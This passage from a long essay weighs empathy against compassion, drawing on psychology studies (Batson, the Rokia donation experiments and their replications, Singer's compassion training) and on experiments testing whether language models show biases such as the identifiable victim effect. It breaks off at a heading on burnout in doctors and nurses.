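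Brazilek and colleagues then removed the references to morality from the instructions. Five of the six models that reasoned before answering had previously driven over fewer than 6% of the animals, but now all six drove over more than 84%. Whatever disposition the models had to spare the animals had very little effect in this game unless the instructions mentioned morality. The shorter instructions did tell them that the score depended only on corn and teamwork, and they may have treated the pigs as pieces in a game. But few people would consider someone compassionate if he spared animals only when somebody was scoring his morality.

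Other researchers have tried to supply the motivation with a much fuller instruction. In a 2025 pilot inspired by Buddhist ideas, they gave GPT-4o the same 100 harmful or risky requests with and without a "boundless care" instruction, which told it to treat the relief of suffering as its main criterion and to show compassion for everyone affected. Its replies averaged 71.6 out of 100 for safety and wisdom with the instruction and 59.4 without it. An instruction that added other contemplative principles, such as holding one's goals lightly, raised the average to 74.7. They also report a very large increase in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other.

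These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o was also the judge, and empathetic tone and depth of wisdom together made up 30% of the score, so a reply could gain points by sounding the way the model had been instructed to sound. The researchers describe prompting as an extrinsic technique and hope to train the principles into models. An instruction does not change the model's weights, and its influence depends on what else is in the prompt.

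*HarvestBench* shows how easily other text can weaken a moral instruction. When Brazilek and colleagues followed the line about morality with four bullet points about how the tractor worked, Claude Sonnet 5 went from driving over 3% of the animals to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the increase was not due to the length of the prompt.

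The models that swerved may not have done so for the animals' sake. All nine drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, which would make sense if they were partly protecting the farmer's property. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided nearly all the animals, but it also avoided nearly all the hay bales, citing possible damage to them in its messages.

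## Choosing whom to help: bias, numbers and fairness

Time and money are limited, so even someone who very much wants to help has to choose whom to help, and Bloom thinks affective empathy does the most damage in these choices. A man who spends the evening with a friend who is frightened about an operation the next day can't spend it with his brother, who has also asked for him, and the money he pays for hospital parking can't go to a malaria charity.

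### The spotlight

Bloom argues that people empathise most readily with those who are near or similar to them, and that empathy takes little account of numbers because nobody can share the feelings of a thousand people at once. He adds that it favours the present over the future. In one of his examples, a vaccine makes an eight-year-old girl very ill. People who see her suffer may want to end the vaccination programme, even if ending it would kill a dozen other children. They cannot feel those children's pain because nobody can know in advance which children would die.

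Prinz makes many of the same charges, and adds that people empathise more readily with those they find cute and that empathy is a weak motive. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) reply that he can't easily hold that empathy is both biased and weak. If it makes people favour one patient over others in greater need, it must be motivating them.

Bloom's remaining complaint is that someone who feels a victim's pain often wants revenge on whoever caused it, or whoever they think caused it. He cites a 2014 experiment by Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin, in which students read about a stranger who was short of money and competing for a small cash prize. The students then chose how much painfully hot sauce her rival would have to taste. Those led to feel for her chose more sauce for the rival, who had done nothing wrong.

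Persson and Savulescu answer that anger at wrongdoers comes from an instinct to repay people in kind, which humans share with many other animals. They argue that empathy with the victim strengthens this anger but doesn't cause it, and that empathy with the offender can restrain it. This is plausible for ordinary revenge. It doesn't explain the result of the hot sauce experiment, because the rival hadn't wronged anyone, but a single experiment on students is weak evidence.

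### A child on a waiting list

Some of the best evidence for Bloom's argument comes from Batson, whose work on electric shocks had made concern look admirable. In 1995, he and his colleagues had students listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a child with a fatal illness. She was on the waiting list of a charity that could make her last years more comfortable but couldn't afford to help every child at once. The students could move her into the group that would get help immediately, but children above her on the list, some of them in greater need, would then have to wait longer.

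Before the interview, Batson's team told some students to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Of the students told to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those told to stay objective.

Sheri and her illness were fictitious, but the students didn't know that. They probably didn't think they were being fair. In a companion experiment, students had to give one of two people a pleasant task and the other an unpleasant one. Those who felt concern for one of the two were more likely to favour that person than to use a fair method. Afterwards, the students who had shown favouritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral, so their concern hadn't changed their idea of fairness, even though they had acted against it.

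In 2020, William McAuliffe and colleagues combined many studies that used these two instructions. They found that people told to imagine someone's feelings report about as much concern as people given no instruction, while people told to stay objective report less. So the 73% may be closer to how people normally behave when they hear about a sick child, and a little detachment may have lowered it to 33%. This interpretation fits Bloom's recommendation of detachment.

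But Batson was again measuring concern, not shared feeling, which makes the experiment weaker support for Bloom. He wants concern to replace shared feeling because he thinks concern is easier to spread evenly. In this experiment, concern for one child led people to move that child ahead of others on the list.

### One child or millions

Bloom relies on the identifiable victim effect to show that empathy is insensitive to numbers. This effect is the tendency to give more to one individual who is described than to a larger group presented only as a statistic. In the best-known demonstration, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her photograph, while others read statistics about food shortages affecting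 millions of Africans.

In one version of the experiment, people who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, and people who read the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43. The statistics seem to have made Rokia's case less moving without making the wider famine more moving.

Small and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by teaching people about it or having them do arithmetic before they decided. Both methods narrowed the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia. The researchers wrote that insight here "seems to breed callousness", a comment quoted in the British Psychological Society's summary of the research.

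Rokia's case differs from a famine in that she has a name and is only one person. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov separated these two differences in *The "identified victim" effect* by asking people to contribute to an expensive treatment for either one sick child or eight. Some people saw the children's names, ages and pictures, and others didn't. Identifying a single child raised contributions considerably, but identifying a group did not. Kogut and Ritov suggested that people see an individual, more than a group, as a coherent whole, and so react to the individual with more distress.

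### How much of the evidence survives

Other researchers later had trouble repeating these famous findings. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would explain about a quarter of 1% of the differences in how much people help. Lee and Feeley thought the effect was reliable mainly for single victims and under conditions that fit Rokia's case, such as a request for money or a photograph of a poor child who bears little blame for being poor.

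Even 0.05 may be too high. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data to allow for journals' tendency to publish positive results and leave out negative ones, and got an estimate of 0.002. They also ran a large preregistered version of the Rokia experiment, publicly committing to a method and analysis before collecting the data. People offered no more to Rokia than to the statistical victims.

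The second experiment also failed to replicate. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's study with 1,835 Americans, compared with 112 students in the original. It made no difference whether there was one child or eight, or whether the children were identified by name and face.

Differences in method might explain why the replications didn't find the original effect. Both asked about imaginary donations, while Small and colleagues had used real money. Majumder and colleagues also capped donations at $5. In one of their groups, 36% of people offered the full amount, and some of them might have offered more without the cap. But Kogut and Ritov had found their effect with imaginary donations too. Their effect appeared among Israeli students but not among American adults, so it can't support a general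 claim about human nature.

The replication supports one of Bloom's complaints better than the original did. The treatment cost $500,000 whether it would save one child or eight, so a donation towards treating the group did eight times as much good. People offered about $3 in either case, favouring neither the single child nor the group. Majumder and colleagues point out that this may violate the principle that bigger problems deserve more resources.

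His complaint about resemblance was also fairly well supported. Majumder and colleagues gave some of the children Russian names and described them as Russian. People offered these children about a quarter of a standard deviation less than children described as American. That difference is small, but much larger than any effect of the names and faces. People also reported less distress about the Russian children and less concern for them.

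That last finding raises the same difficulty as Sheri's waiting list. If Bloom were right that concern is less biased than shared feeling, people's concern for the Russian children might have held steady while their distress fell. Persson and Savulescu had predicted otherwise, arguing that compassion and concern favour the near, the friendly and the single case just as empathy does, probably because they come from empathy. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that people shouldn't let their feelings decide whom to help than for any claim about which feelings they should have.

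### Nadia and the hundred children

Suppose a donor has $10,000. It will buy ten more healthy years for Nadia, a girl whose photograph he has seen, or one more healthy year for each of 100 children he knows nothing about. If he counts every year equally, helping Nadia adds 10 years and helping the other children adds 100. To prefer helping Nadia, he would have to value each of her years more than ten times as much as one of theirs.

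Now suppose he multiplies each benefit by how close he feels to the child who receives it. Call his closeness to Nadia *w* and his closeness to each of the hundred others *v*. Helping Nadia is worth 10*w* to him, and helping the others is worth 100*v*. He chooses Nadia only if 10*w* is greater than 100*v*, so *w* must be more than ten times *v*. If he feels nine times as close to her, he still helps the others. If he feels eleven times as close, he helps Nadia, and the children gain 90 fewer healthy years in total.

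A father would easily pass that point for his own daughter, but a stranger looking at a photograph is less likely to. On these assumptions, a large difference in numbers protects the donor's choice from a good deal of favouritism.

It protects him only if he responds to the numbers. Suppose his feeling for a group grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 children move him only ten times as much as one. Helping them is then worth 10*v* to him, which ties with helping Nadia if he feels equally close to everybody, and the slightest preference for her is enough to make him choose her. If his feeling doesn't grow with the size of the group, helping the hundred is worth only *v*, and he will choose Nadia unless he feels more than ten times as close to the others as he does to her. So insensitivity to numbers, the complaint that held up better in the replications, can do more harm than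 favouritism.

The donor might have a respectable reason to choose Nadia. Some people think a large benefit to one person can matter more than small benefits to many, even when the small ones add up to more. This reason doesn't depend on her name or photograph, so he can test whether he is acting on it by imagining that he knows all about the hundred children and nothing about Nadia. If he would then choose the hundred, it wasn't his reason for choosing her.

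Favouritism is also less serious when it doesn't reduce the total benefit. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, distinguishes a weak form of such preferences, in which the projects are equally efficient, from a strong form, in which they are not. If $10,000 would buy 100 healthy years either way, a donor who favoured the child he had seen wouldn't reduce the total, but fairness might still require him to toss a coin.

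### Pointing the spotlight

Several psychologists accept that empathy is often biased but deny that it has to be. The psychologist Daryl Cameron argues that people partly choose when to empathise. In a 2011 experiment with Keith Payne, people felt less for eight suffering children than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. Cameron and Payne concluded that people suppress their feelings when they see that a large number of victims could become expensive or overwhelming. If so, their insensitivity to numbers is partly self-protection rather than a limit on what they can feel.

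Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, also treats empathy as something that depends on motivation. He and his colleagues Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck reported in 2014 that people who believe they can develop their empathy make more effort when empathizing is difficult. For example, they spent longer listening to an emotional story told by someone of another race.

People can choose not to empathise. In 2019, Cameron and colleagues repeatedly let people choose between empathising with a person in a picture and describing the person's appearance. In most rounds people chose to describe, largely because empathising felt like hard work. They avoided empathising even though it cost them no money, so it seems optimistic to expect them to do it for strangers who need money.

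Persson and Savulescu rely on reflection to direct empathy. They first redefine empathy as imagining having another person's feelings. Someone who empathises with a man who has hit his thumb with a hammer imagines feeling the pain, but doesn't feel it in his own thumb. People can imagine things on purpose, so on this definition they can empathise on purpose.

Their simplest example involves only one person. If a woman hears that she will be in acute pain this afternoon, she imagines it at once and tries desperately to avoid it. If the pain is due next year, she hardly imagines it. But she can reason that next year's pain will be just as real when it comes, and deliberately picture it until she is worried enough to see a doctor. In the same way, she can notice that she recoils from a dirty or disfigured man, realise that his appearance doesn't make his suffering matter less, and make an effort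 to imagine that suffering.

They also suggest that, when many people need help, the donor could pick any one of the hundred children, imagine that child's suffering vividly, and then tell himself that each of the other 99 is suffering just as much. They admit that this won't make his concern a hundred times as great, but they think it will be better than nothing. They think that getting rid of empathy altogether might leave him caring only about his present self.

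Prinz wants people to judge types of action and avoid thinking about victims. Persson and Savulescu reply that somebody who never thought about victims might not care enough to be outraged on their behalf.

It is less clear that they disagree with Bloom. In their account, the donor first works out by reason that the hundred children matter more, and only then uses imagination to make himself want to help them. They accept that fair policies may be best devised without empathy, as Bloom argues, but doubt that people would carry them out without it. Bloom says that if he could design a child, he would hesitate to leave out empathy but would make sure that reasoning could direct and override it. They differ from Bloom mainly on whether real people can control their empathy well enough to make it worth having.

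*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups who make unusual sacrifices for strangers, effective altruists and people who had donated an organ. It suggests that empathy and reasoning may work together against the tendency to favour one's own group.

### The biases of reasoning

Reasoning can be biased too. A man who feels no sympathy for a beggar can find a reason to keep his money, such as that the beggar will spend it on drink. If he does feel sympathy, he can find reasons why this beggar deserves help more than most. Batson's students who tossed a coin to assign tasks were in a way reasoning about fairness, but they still ended up with the better task more often than chance would predict.

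Calculation can also be biased without anyone noticing, because it looks neutral. Health economists often count a year of life with a disability as worth less than a year in full health. This makes some sense when they compare treatments that prevent disability. But if a hospital uses the same figures to decide whose life to save, it will tend to choose a healthy patient over a disabled one, even if nobody there dislikes disabled people.

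Bloom can reply that people find such mistakes by reasoning more carefully, and that a formula is easier to check than a feeling. A critic can indeed read the hospital's figures and object to them, while the father who favours his daughter has no figures to read. But careful reasoning doesn't help if it leaves people unwilling to give. If the donors in the Rokia experiment became fairer mainly by giving less, a charity that removed her photograph would have had less money for everybody.

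### Bloom's prediction about chatbots

If shared feeling makes people unfair, a machine without it ought to be fairer. Bloom drew this conclusion in *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, a September 2025 interview in Nautilus, saying that chatbots lack empathy and therefore, assuming they have other capacities, "should be less biased than people are". For example, he thought an AI therapist would be less likely than a human one to be prejudiced against a patient with a foreign accent.

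In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested part of this prediction by running the Rokia experiment on 16 language models from nine companies. Each model read that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to relieve a food crisis. It then read either a description of one child or statistics about millions of people. Raiyan ran ten experiments in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers.

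In the first experiment, the models gave the child $4.06 on average and the statistical victims $3.79. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the single-victim effect that Lee and Feeley found in people. But the models differed greatly, as these examples show.

| Model | Average gift after reading about the child | Average gift after reading the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
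| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

Eight of the 16 models gave reliably more to the child. Two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, gave reliably more after reading the statistics. The other six showed no reliable difference, and two of those gave the full $5 every time.

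Raiyan suspects that training on human ratings makes the bias worse, because people reward answers that sound warm. The main evidence is a comparison of two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and one without. The trained version's bias was almost three times as large in standard deviations, but only slightly larger in money, at 99 cents compared with 86. The trained version gave the child $5 every time, so its answers varied less, and dividing a similar gap by a smaller spread gives a larger number. The training may well have made the model more generous, but this comparison gives little reason to think it made it much more partial.

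### Step-by-step reasoning

Bloom expects reasoning to correct the bias, and Raiyan also tested this. The models received either no instruction to reason or one of three instructions. The general instruction was to think step by step about the situation, the donation's impact and the effective use of charitable money. The empathetic one was to think about the victims' daily suffering, and the utilitarian one was to think about lives saved per dollar and how to do the most good overall.

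| Instruction | Average gift to the child | Average gift to the statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 |
| General step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 |

The general instruction more than doubled the gap, from 17 to 42 cents. Raiyan suggests that a model which starts from a sad story writes sympathetic sentences that build on each other until a large gift seems to follow. This is a guess, since Raiyan did not analyse the models' written reasoning. If it is right, the process would resemble the way people find reasons for what they already feel like doing.

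Only the utilitarian instruction removed the gap. It raised gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents without lowering gifts to the child. In Small and colleagues' experiments with people, gifts became fairer only because people gave less to Rokia.

Teaching the models about the bias backfired. When Raiyan asked them to explain the identifiable victim effect, they did so correctly 94.5% of the time. Yet after reading a paragraph about it, they gave just as much to the child and 18 cents less to the statistical victims. People who learned about the effect had instead given less to Rokia, so the models' result is closer to the reverse of the human one, though Raiyan likens the two.

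The models also failed to give more when there were more victims. They gave an average of $3.29 when there was one victim and $2.38 when there were three million. When each child had a full life story, they gave eight children the same amount as one. With $5 to divide between Rokia and a fund for millions of others, they gave her $2.47, gave the fund $1.28 and kept the rest.

These results are hard to interpret because, in every experiment after the first, Raiyan told the models that they were in a study and should answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that favours Rokia under this instruction may be imitating a typical donor. The models may also have recognised the experiment, since Rokia's story appears in many books and articles about psychology. That would explain why the effect was stronger in models than in people, because the models were trained on accounts of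 how people are supposed to behave, which didn't match how people behaved in the replications.

### Bias between groups

Bloom's example of the foreign accent is about prejudice between groups, unlike his example of Rokia and the famine. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, studied this in four small or medium-sized models. They gave the model an identity, for example by telling it that it was a white person. The model then read a short account of something that had happened to someone, such as a string of job rejections, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly that person had felt a named emotion. They kept the 6,050 accounts the same and changed only the groups assigned to the model and the person in the account.

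The models generally predicted stronger emotions for people in their own assigned group. The scores below measure this gap in standard deviations of the average ratings, and a positive score means the model rated its own group's feelings as stronger.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
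| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

These scores measure how closely the ratings tracked group membership, but not how many points out of 100 separated the groups. The religious gaps in Mistral-7B and the larger Llama model were small enough to be due to chance. The larger Llama model was also much less biased than the smaller one, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

As in most of Raiyan's experiments, the models were playing a part, so they may have been predicting how a white or Christian reader would react rather than showing prejudice of their own. The finding would matter most if a company gave its chatbot such an identity, or if a model inferred a user's background and adjusted its answers to match.

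Raiyan's last experiment compared victims from places at different cultural distances from the United States. When the victims were fully described children, the models gave an average of $4.08 to those from the nearest places and $3.80 to those from the furthest. Much of the difference came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 and $2.76, while several others gave $5 to everybody. So Bloom's prediction fits the results on distance better than those on single victims, at least for some models, though none of these experiments involved a therapist or an accent.

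### How a system can inherit bias without feeling

A bias produced by feeling can continue without it, but Bloom's argument assumes that it can't. If a bank trains a program on thirty years of decisions by loan officers who disliked lending to people from one part of town, the program will learn to turn those people down. It dislikes nobody, but it copies decisions that were shaped by the officers' feelings.

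Language models can acquire a preference for Rokia in the same way. Charities have long put a named child at the top of their appeals because fundraisers believe it works, and journalists open reports on famines with one family. In such writing, a child's name, age and village tend to come before words of pity and requests for money, while a figure in the millions tends to come before policy and economics. A model trained to predict the next token learns these patterns, so a description of Rokia in its instructions makes a generous reply more likely, without the model needing to feel sorry for her.

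*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) gives a similar explanation for a related bias. Saim and Jiang took thousands of everyday moral problems, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and added a word for how the narrator felt. Seven models then rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7. In the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, a positive emotion such as joy raised the rating by an average of 1.21 points and a negative one lowered it by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less.

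Saim and Jiang think the models learned to link emotional words with moral verdicts from text by people whose feelings had influenced their judgements. But they didn't find the same systematic shifts when they asked people to rate the altered problems. So a model can learn an association from human writing and apply it more rigidly than people do.

A language model can also pick up one human bias and miss another. People tend to think better of someone's character when they learn that the person has been a victim, which could distort a court case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found the same tendency in language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its rating of a victim's character by 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, while DeepSeek V3.1 raised its rating by 0.5, close to the human figure. People also tend to think less of victims who had consented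 to something beforehand, but none of the models rated those victims lower.

Lacking empathy may make a system easier to correct, but it doesn't make the system impartial. Raiyan removed the preference for the child with a single instruction, and the models had no pity to overcome in following it. But they would presumably have followed an instruction to favour Rokia just as readily. Someone also has to decide what counts as impartial. A model that maximises healthy years per dollar will always help the hundred children over Nadia, and whoever writes its instructions has to decide whether her ten years deserve extra weight.

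## Whether compassion lasts longer than empathy

The friend's operation goes well, but she needs three months to recover. In the first week, the man who sat with her beforehand visits every evening. By the ninth week she is out of danger but still in pain and often miserable, and he has started finding reasons to go straight home from work. He may be staying away because he feels her misery every time he visits.

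Bloom takes his distinction between empathy and compassion from Tania Singer and Matthieu Ricard, who think that sharing pain exhausts helpers while compassion sustains them. Carla Joinson wrote about "compassion fatigue" in nurses in 1992, and people now use the term for exhaustion in anyone who cares for those in distress. Singer (2025) calls the term a misnomer in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*. She argues that when shared feeling becomes too intense, helpers lose track of whose suffering it is and fall into empathic distress, another name for personal distress. They then want to withdraw, and over the years they may burn out. She prefers "empathic distress fatigue", and Ricard uses "empathy fatigue".

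If compassion does last longer than empathy, Bloom has an argument against shared feeling that doesn't depend on bias, because even someone with only one friend to look after would do better not to share her pain.

### A monk in the scanner

Singer became known for a 2004 experiment on couples. One partner lay in a brain scanner while the other sat next to it, and a signal on a screen showed which of them was about to get a shock that felt like a bee sting. When the partner outside the scanner got the shock, the person inside showed activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, but not in the regions that register where pain is felt. The two active regions process how unpleasant pain is.

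Later studies convinced her that this response was fragile. For example, football fans showed it when a fellow supporter got a shock, but not when a rival did. She wondered whether people could train their empathy to be steadier. Researchers who study trained brains usually begin with experts, so she looked for an expert in empathy and found Ricard, a monk and former biochemist.

Ricard (2015), in *From Empathy to Compassion in a Neuroscience Laboratory*, describes working with Singer in 2007 at Rainer Goebel's laboratory in Maastricht, where they could watch Ricard's brain activity in real time. Singer asked him to feel strong empathy for people who were suffering, but the activity she expected didn't appear. In Mind & Life Podcast's *The Power of Two* (2025), she recalls wondering whether he was thinking about dessert. He explained that he had been meditating on compassion, by which he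 meant love and kindness towards those who suffer.

The next morning Ricard tried to feel empathy alone, without any love or kindness. He had just seen a BBC documentary about disabled children in a Romanian hospital, one of them so frail that walking had broken his leg. For almost an hour, with short rests, Ricard pictured these children and shared their pain as intensely as he could. He found it intolerable, felt powerless, and says it led him to burnout.

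Singer then offered to let him switch to compassion. The images of the children stayed just as vivid, but he now felt courage and love, and imagined taking them in his arms. According to Singer, the same brain regions as in her experiment on couples were active while he empathised, and regions linked with reward and affection were active while he felt compassion.

Ricard's experience was a good reason to do a proper study, but it is weak evidence by itself. He had practised compassion for decades and already thought highly of it. He had also spent the hour of empathy suppressing the kindness that would normally have come with it, which few hospital visitors would do. And a person can feel drained after a terrible hour without having burnout, which psychologists usually define as lasting exhaustion, cynicism about one's work and a sense of achieving little.

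### The Buddhist distinction

Ricard's contrast has a long history. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* (Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017) lists four attitudes that Buddhists try to cultivate towards all beings: loving-kindness, compassion, joy in others' good fortune, and equanimity. In compassion meditation, the meditator pictures someone suffering and wishes for the suffering to end, often by repeating a phrase such as "May he be free from mental suffering". Equanimity is a calm attitude towards whatever happens to people, good or bad.

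The meditator can hold that wish without suffering too. Buddhaghosa, who wrote an influential meditation manual in the fifth century, called cruelty the far enemy of compassion and grief its near enemy, meaning that people easily mistake grief for compassion. Bloom cites a similar distinction that the philosopher Charles Goodman found in Mahayana texts, between "great compassion," which is free of attachment and distress, and "sentimental compassion," which wears out the person who feels it.

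Ricard doesn't reject shared feeling, however. In the training he describes, meditators begin by imagining suffering until it becomes unbearable, which makes them want to relieve it. He thinks empathy alerts people to suffering, and their love then turns into compassion. He warns against empathy without love, which he compares to an electric pump that overheats because no water is running through it. Singer agrees that most people feel empathy first, but says that experts like Ricard can go straight to compassion.

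### Training people in empathy and compassion

In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (2013), Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues trained 28 women in compassion and compared them with 30 women who learned a memory technique. All were aged 18 to 35. The compassion group took a six-hour course in loving-kindness meditation. They pictured someone they loved, such as a child, built up a feeling of warmth, and then tried to extend it to themselves, someone they felt neutral about, someone in difficulty and finally strangers. The memory group learned to attach words to places on an imagined route through Zurich. Both groups also had evening classes or practised at home.

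Before and after the training, the women lay in a scanner and watched 24 silent films, each 10 to 18 seconds long. Half the films showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and half showed people going about their daily lives. After each film, the women rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10. They saw different films the second time, so they could not get used to them.

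Compassion training increased positive feelings, even during the distressing films, while memory training did not. Klimecki and colleagues had also expected negative feelings to fall, but found no such drop. Before the training, women in the compassion group who reported more empathy also tended to report more negative feeling, with a correlation of 0.69, which fell to 0.15 afterwards. The correlation fell partly because the women now reported more empathy with the people in the everyday films, but the change fits Ricard's view that empathy need not be miserable if kindness comes with it.

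In the scanner, the compassion group's response to the distressing films increased in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen, the pallidum and a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine. Other researchers had linked these regions to reward, affection and love. However, Klimecki and colleagues had encouraged the women to use their new skills while watching, so the results show what people can feel when they try, which may differ from what they feel in everyday life.

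The first study didn't train anyone in empathy. The second, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), which Ricard co-wrote, did. It compared 25 women who trained first in empathy and then in compassion with 28 who trained their memory throughout. Klimecki and Singer describe the procedure in *The Compassionate Brain* (2017). For about a week, the first group imagined a series of people and tried to feel their suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain". For another week, they practised kindness and good wishes towards people who were suffering. Each week began with a full day's course, followed by one-hour evening sessions and practice at home. Everyone watched the films at the start, after the first week and at the end.

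Empathy training increased the women's negative feelings both when they watched films of people suffering and when they watched films of everyday life. Ricard recalls that one participant began to see suffering everywhere among the other passengers on her morning train. Activity also rose in the anterior insula and the nearby mid-cingulate cortex. After the compassion training, the women's negative feelings fell back to their starting level and their positive feelings rose. Activity increased in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the striatum and a part of the anterior cingulate cortex that lies further forward.

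This is the best direct evidence for the contrast between empathy and compassion, but it has serious limits. The groups were small and contained only women, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to the two kinds of training. Every woman in the first group did the empathy training before the compassion training. Their negative feelings may have fallen in the second week because they were practising compassion, or because they had stopped trying to feel other people's pain. Comparing them with the memory group can't show which, because the memory group had never done the empathy exercise. A comparison with a group that did a week of empathy training and then rested could have. The earlier study makes the second explanation more plausible, because compassion training alone did not reduce negative feelings in that study.

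The empathy training also taught an extreme kind of empathy. Klimecki and Singer themselves describe personal distress as sharing someone's suffering almost as if it were happening to oneself. That is close to what they told the women to do, and to the kind of imagining that had distressed Batson's participants. So the second study may show only that practising personal distress is unpleasant. Someone who shares a little of a friend's sadness, and always remembers that it is the friend's, might have felt much better than these women did.

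Compassion and shared feeling probably overlap in the brains of most people, even if Ricard can separate them after 35 years of practice. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* cites a meta-analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies that linked compassion to the anterior insula and the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate, largely the same regions that respond when people share pain. The meta-analysis found no consistent link with the orbitofrontal cortex, perhaps because few of the studies used loving-kindness meditation.

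Singer's group had better evidence that the training affects behaviour. In a computer game, two players looked for treasure in a maze, and one sometimes needed a key from the other to get through a gate. Klimecki and Singer report that people helped more after several days of compassion training, but not after memory training. In another experiment they describe, people who had trained in compassion were more likely to give up a seat to someone on crutches, but so were people who had trained in mindfulness, which mainly teaches attention.

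### Longer training and a placebo

The training in those studies took a week or two. The ReSource project, also led by Singer, lasted nine months and involved 332 men and women in groups matched for age, income, IQ and personality. It had three modules of three months each. One trained attention, one trained care through loving-kindness meditation and conversations with a partner, and one taught people to take others' perspectives. Two groups did all three modules, beginning with attention and then doing the other two in opposite orders. A third group did only the care module, and the remaining participants had no training.

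In *Differential benefits of mental training types*, Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020) showed the participants videos of people talking about their lives and asked how much compassion they felt. Overall, compassion rose most after the care module, but those three months of training reliably increased it only when they came straight after the attention module. In that case, participants' compassion rose by 0.68 standard deviations more than that of untrained people. The difference was 0.13 when the care module came first and 0.22 when it came last, and either of these could be due to chance.

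Singer also reports that people's levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose less in a stressful social situation after the care module, which might support the idea that compassion makes people resilient. But cortisol also rose less after the perspective module, which trained understanding rather than warmth. Both modules included a daily exercise with a partner, which may explain the effect. The participants were also facing their own stress, so the result is weak evidence of how they would cope with somebody else's.

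In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023), Silveira, Godara and Singer tested a shorter programme and did assign their 218 participants at random. For ten weeks, participants used an app either to meditate alone or to talk with a partner each day about something difficult and something they were grateful for. Both groups described themselves as more compassionate afterwards, but the compassion they reported feeling for people in videos did not rise reliably. Their empathy also rose. If empathy wears people out and compassion protects them, a programme that increases both could have either effect, and ten weeks is too short to show which.

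People who spend a month learning to be compassionate know what the researchers hope to see, so *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) included a placebo. The study randomly assigned 57 adults to three groups for four weeks. One group did about 20 minutes of compassion meditation a day. Another used a saltwater nasal spray that they believed contained oxytocin, a hormone that would make them more compassionate. All but one still believed this at the end. Both groups also heard a true story each day about someone suffering, such as an orphan or a homeless veteran. The third group only listened to the stories.

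Before and after the four weeks, everyone heard 24 stories and could give some of their earnings from the experiment to a charity helping the person in each one. They also answered questions, including how much tenderness they felt and how much they blamed the person for what had happened. The table shows how much more the meditators improved over the four weeks than each of the other groups.

| Compared with | Compassionate feelings and judgements (standard deviations) | Average donation |
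|---|---|---|
| People who only heard the stories | 1.17 | $8.17 |
| People who used the fake oxytocin | 0.69 | $5.95 |

The $5.95 difference could easily be due to chance, though the other differences probably are not. In the brain scans, the meditators' response in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose compared with people who only listened, but compared with the placebo group, the rise appeared only under a looser statistical test. Ashar and colleagues conclude that a placebo effect explains part of what compassion meditation does. They estimate that a reliable comparison with the placebo would need about 45 people per group, more than twice as many as they had.

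The results for the people who only listened may matter more for the friend's ninth week. After a month of hearing one sad story a day, they felt less for the people in the stories and gave less to them, while the meditators felt more than before and gave about the same. Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring whether compassion lasts. It suggests that caring can fade with repetition and that practice can prevent this. It doesn't show that shared feeling caused the fading, since the listeners may just have got used to the stories. The meditation also taught equanimity, so learning to stay calm may explain part of the effect.

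### Burnout in doctors and nurses

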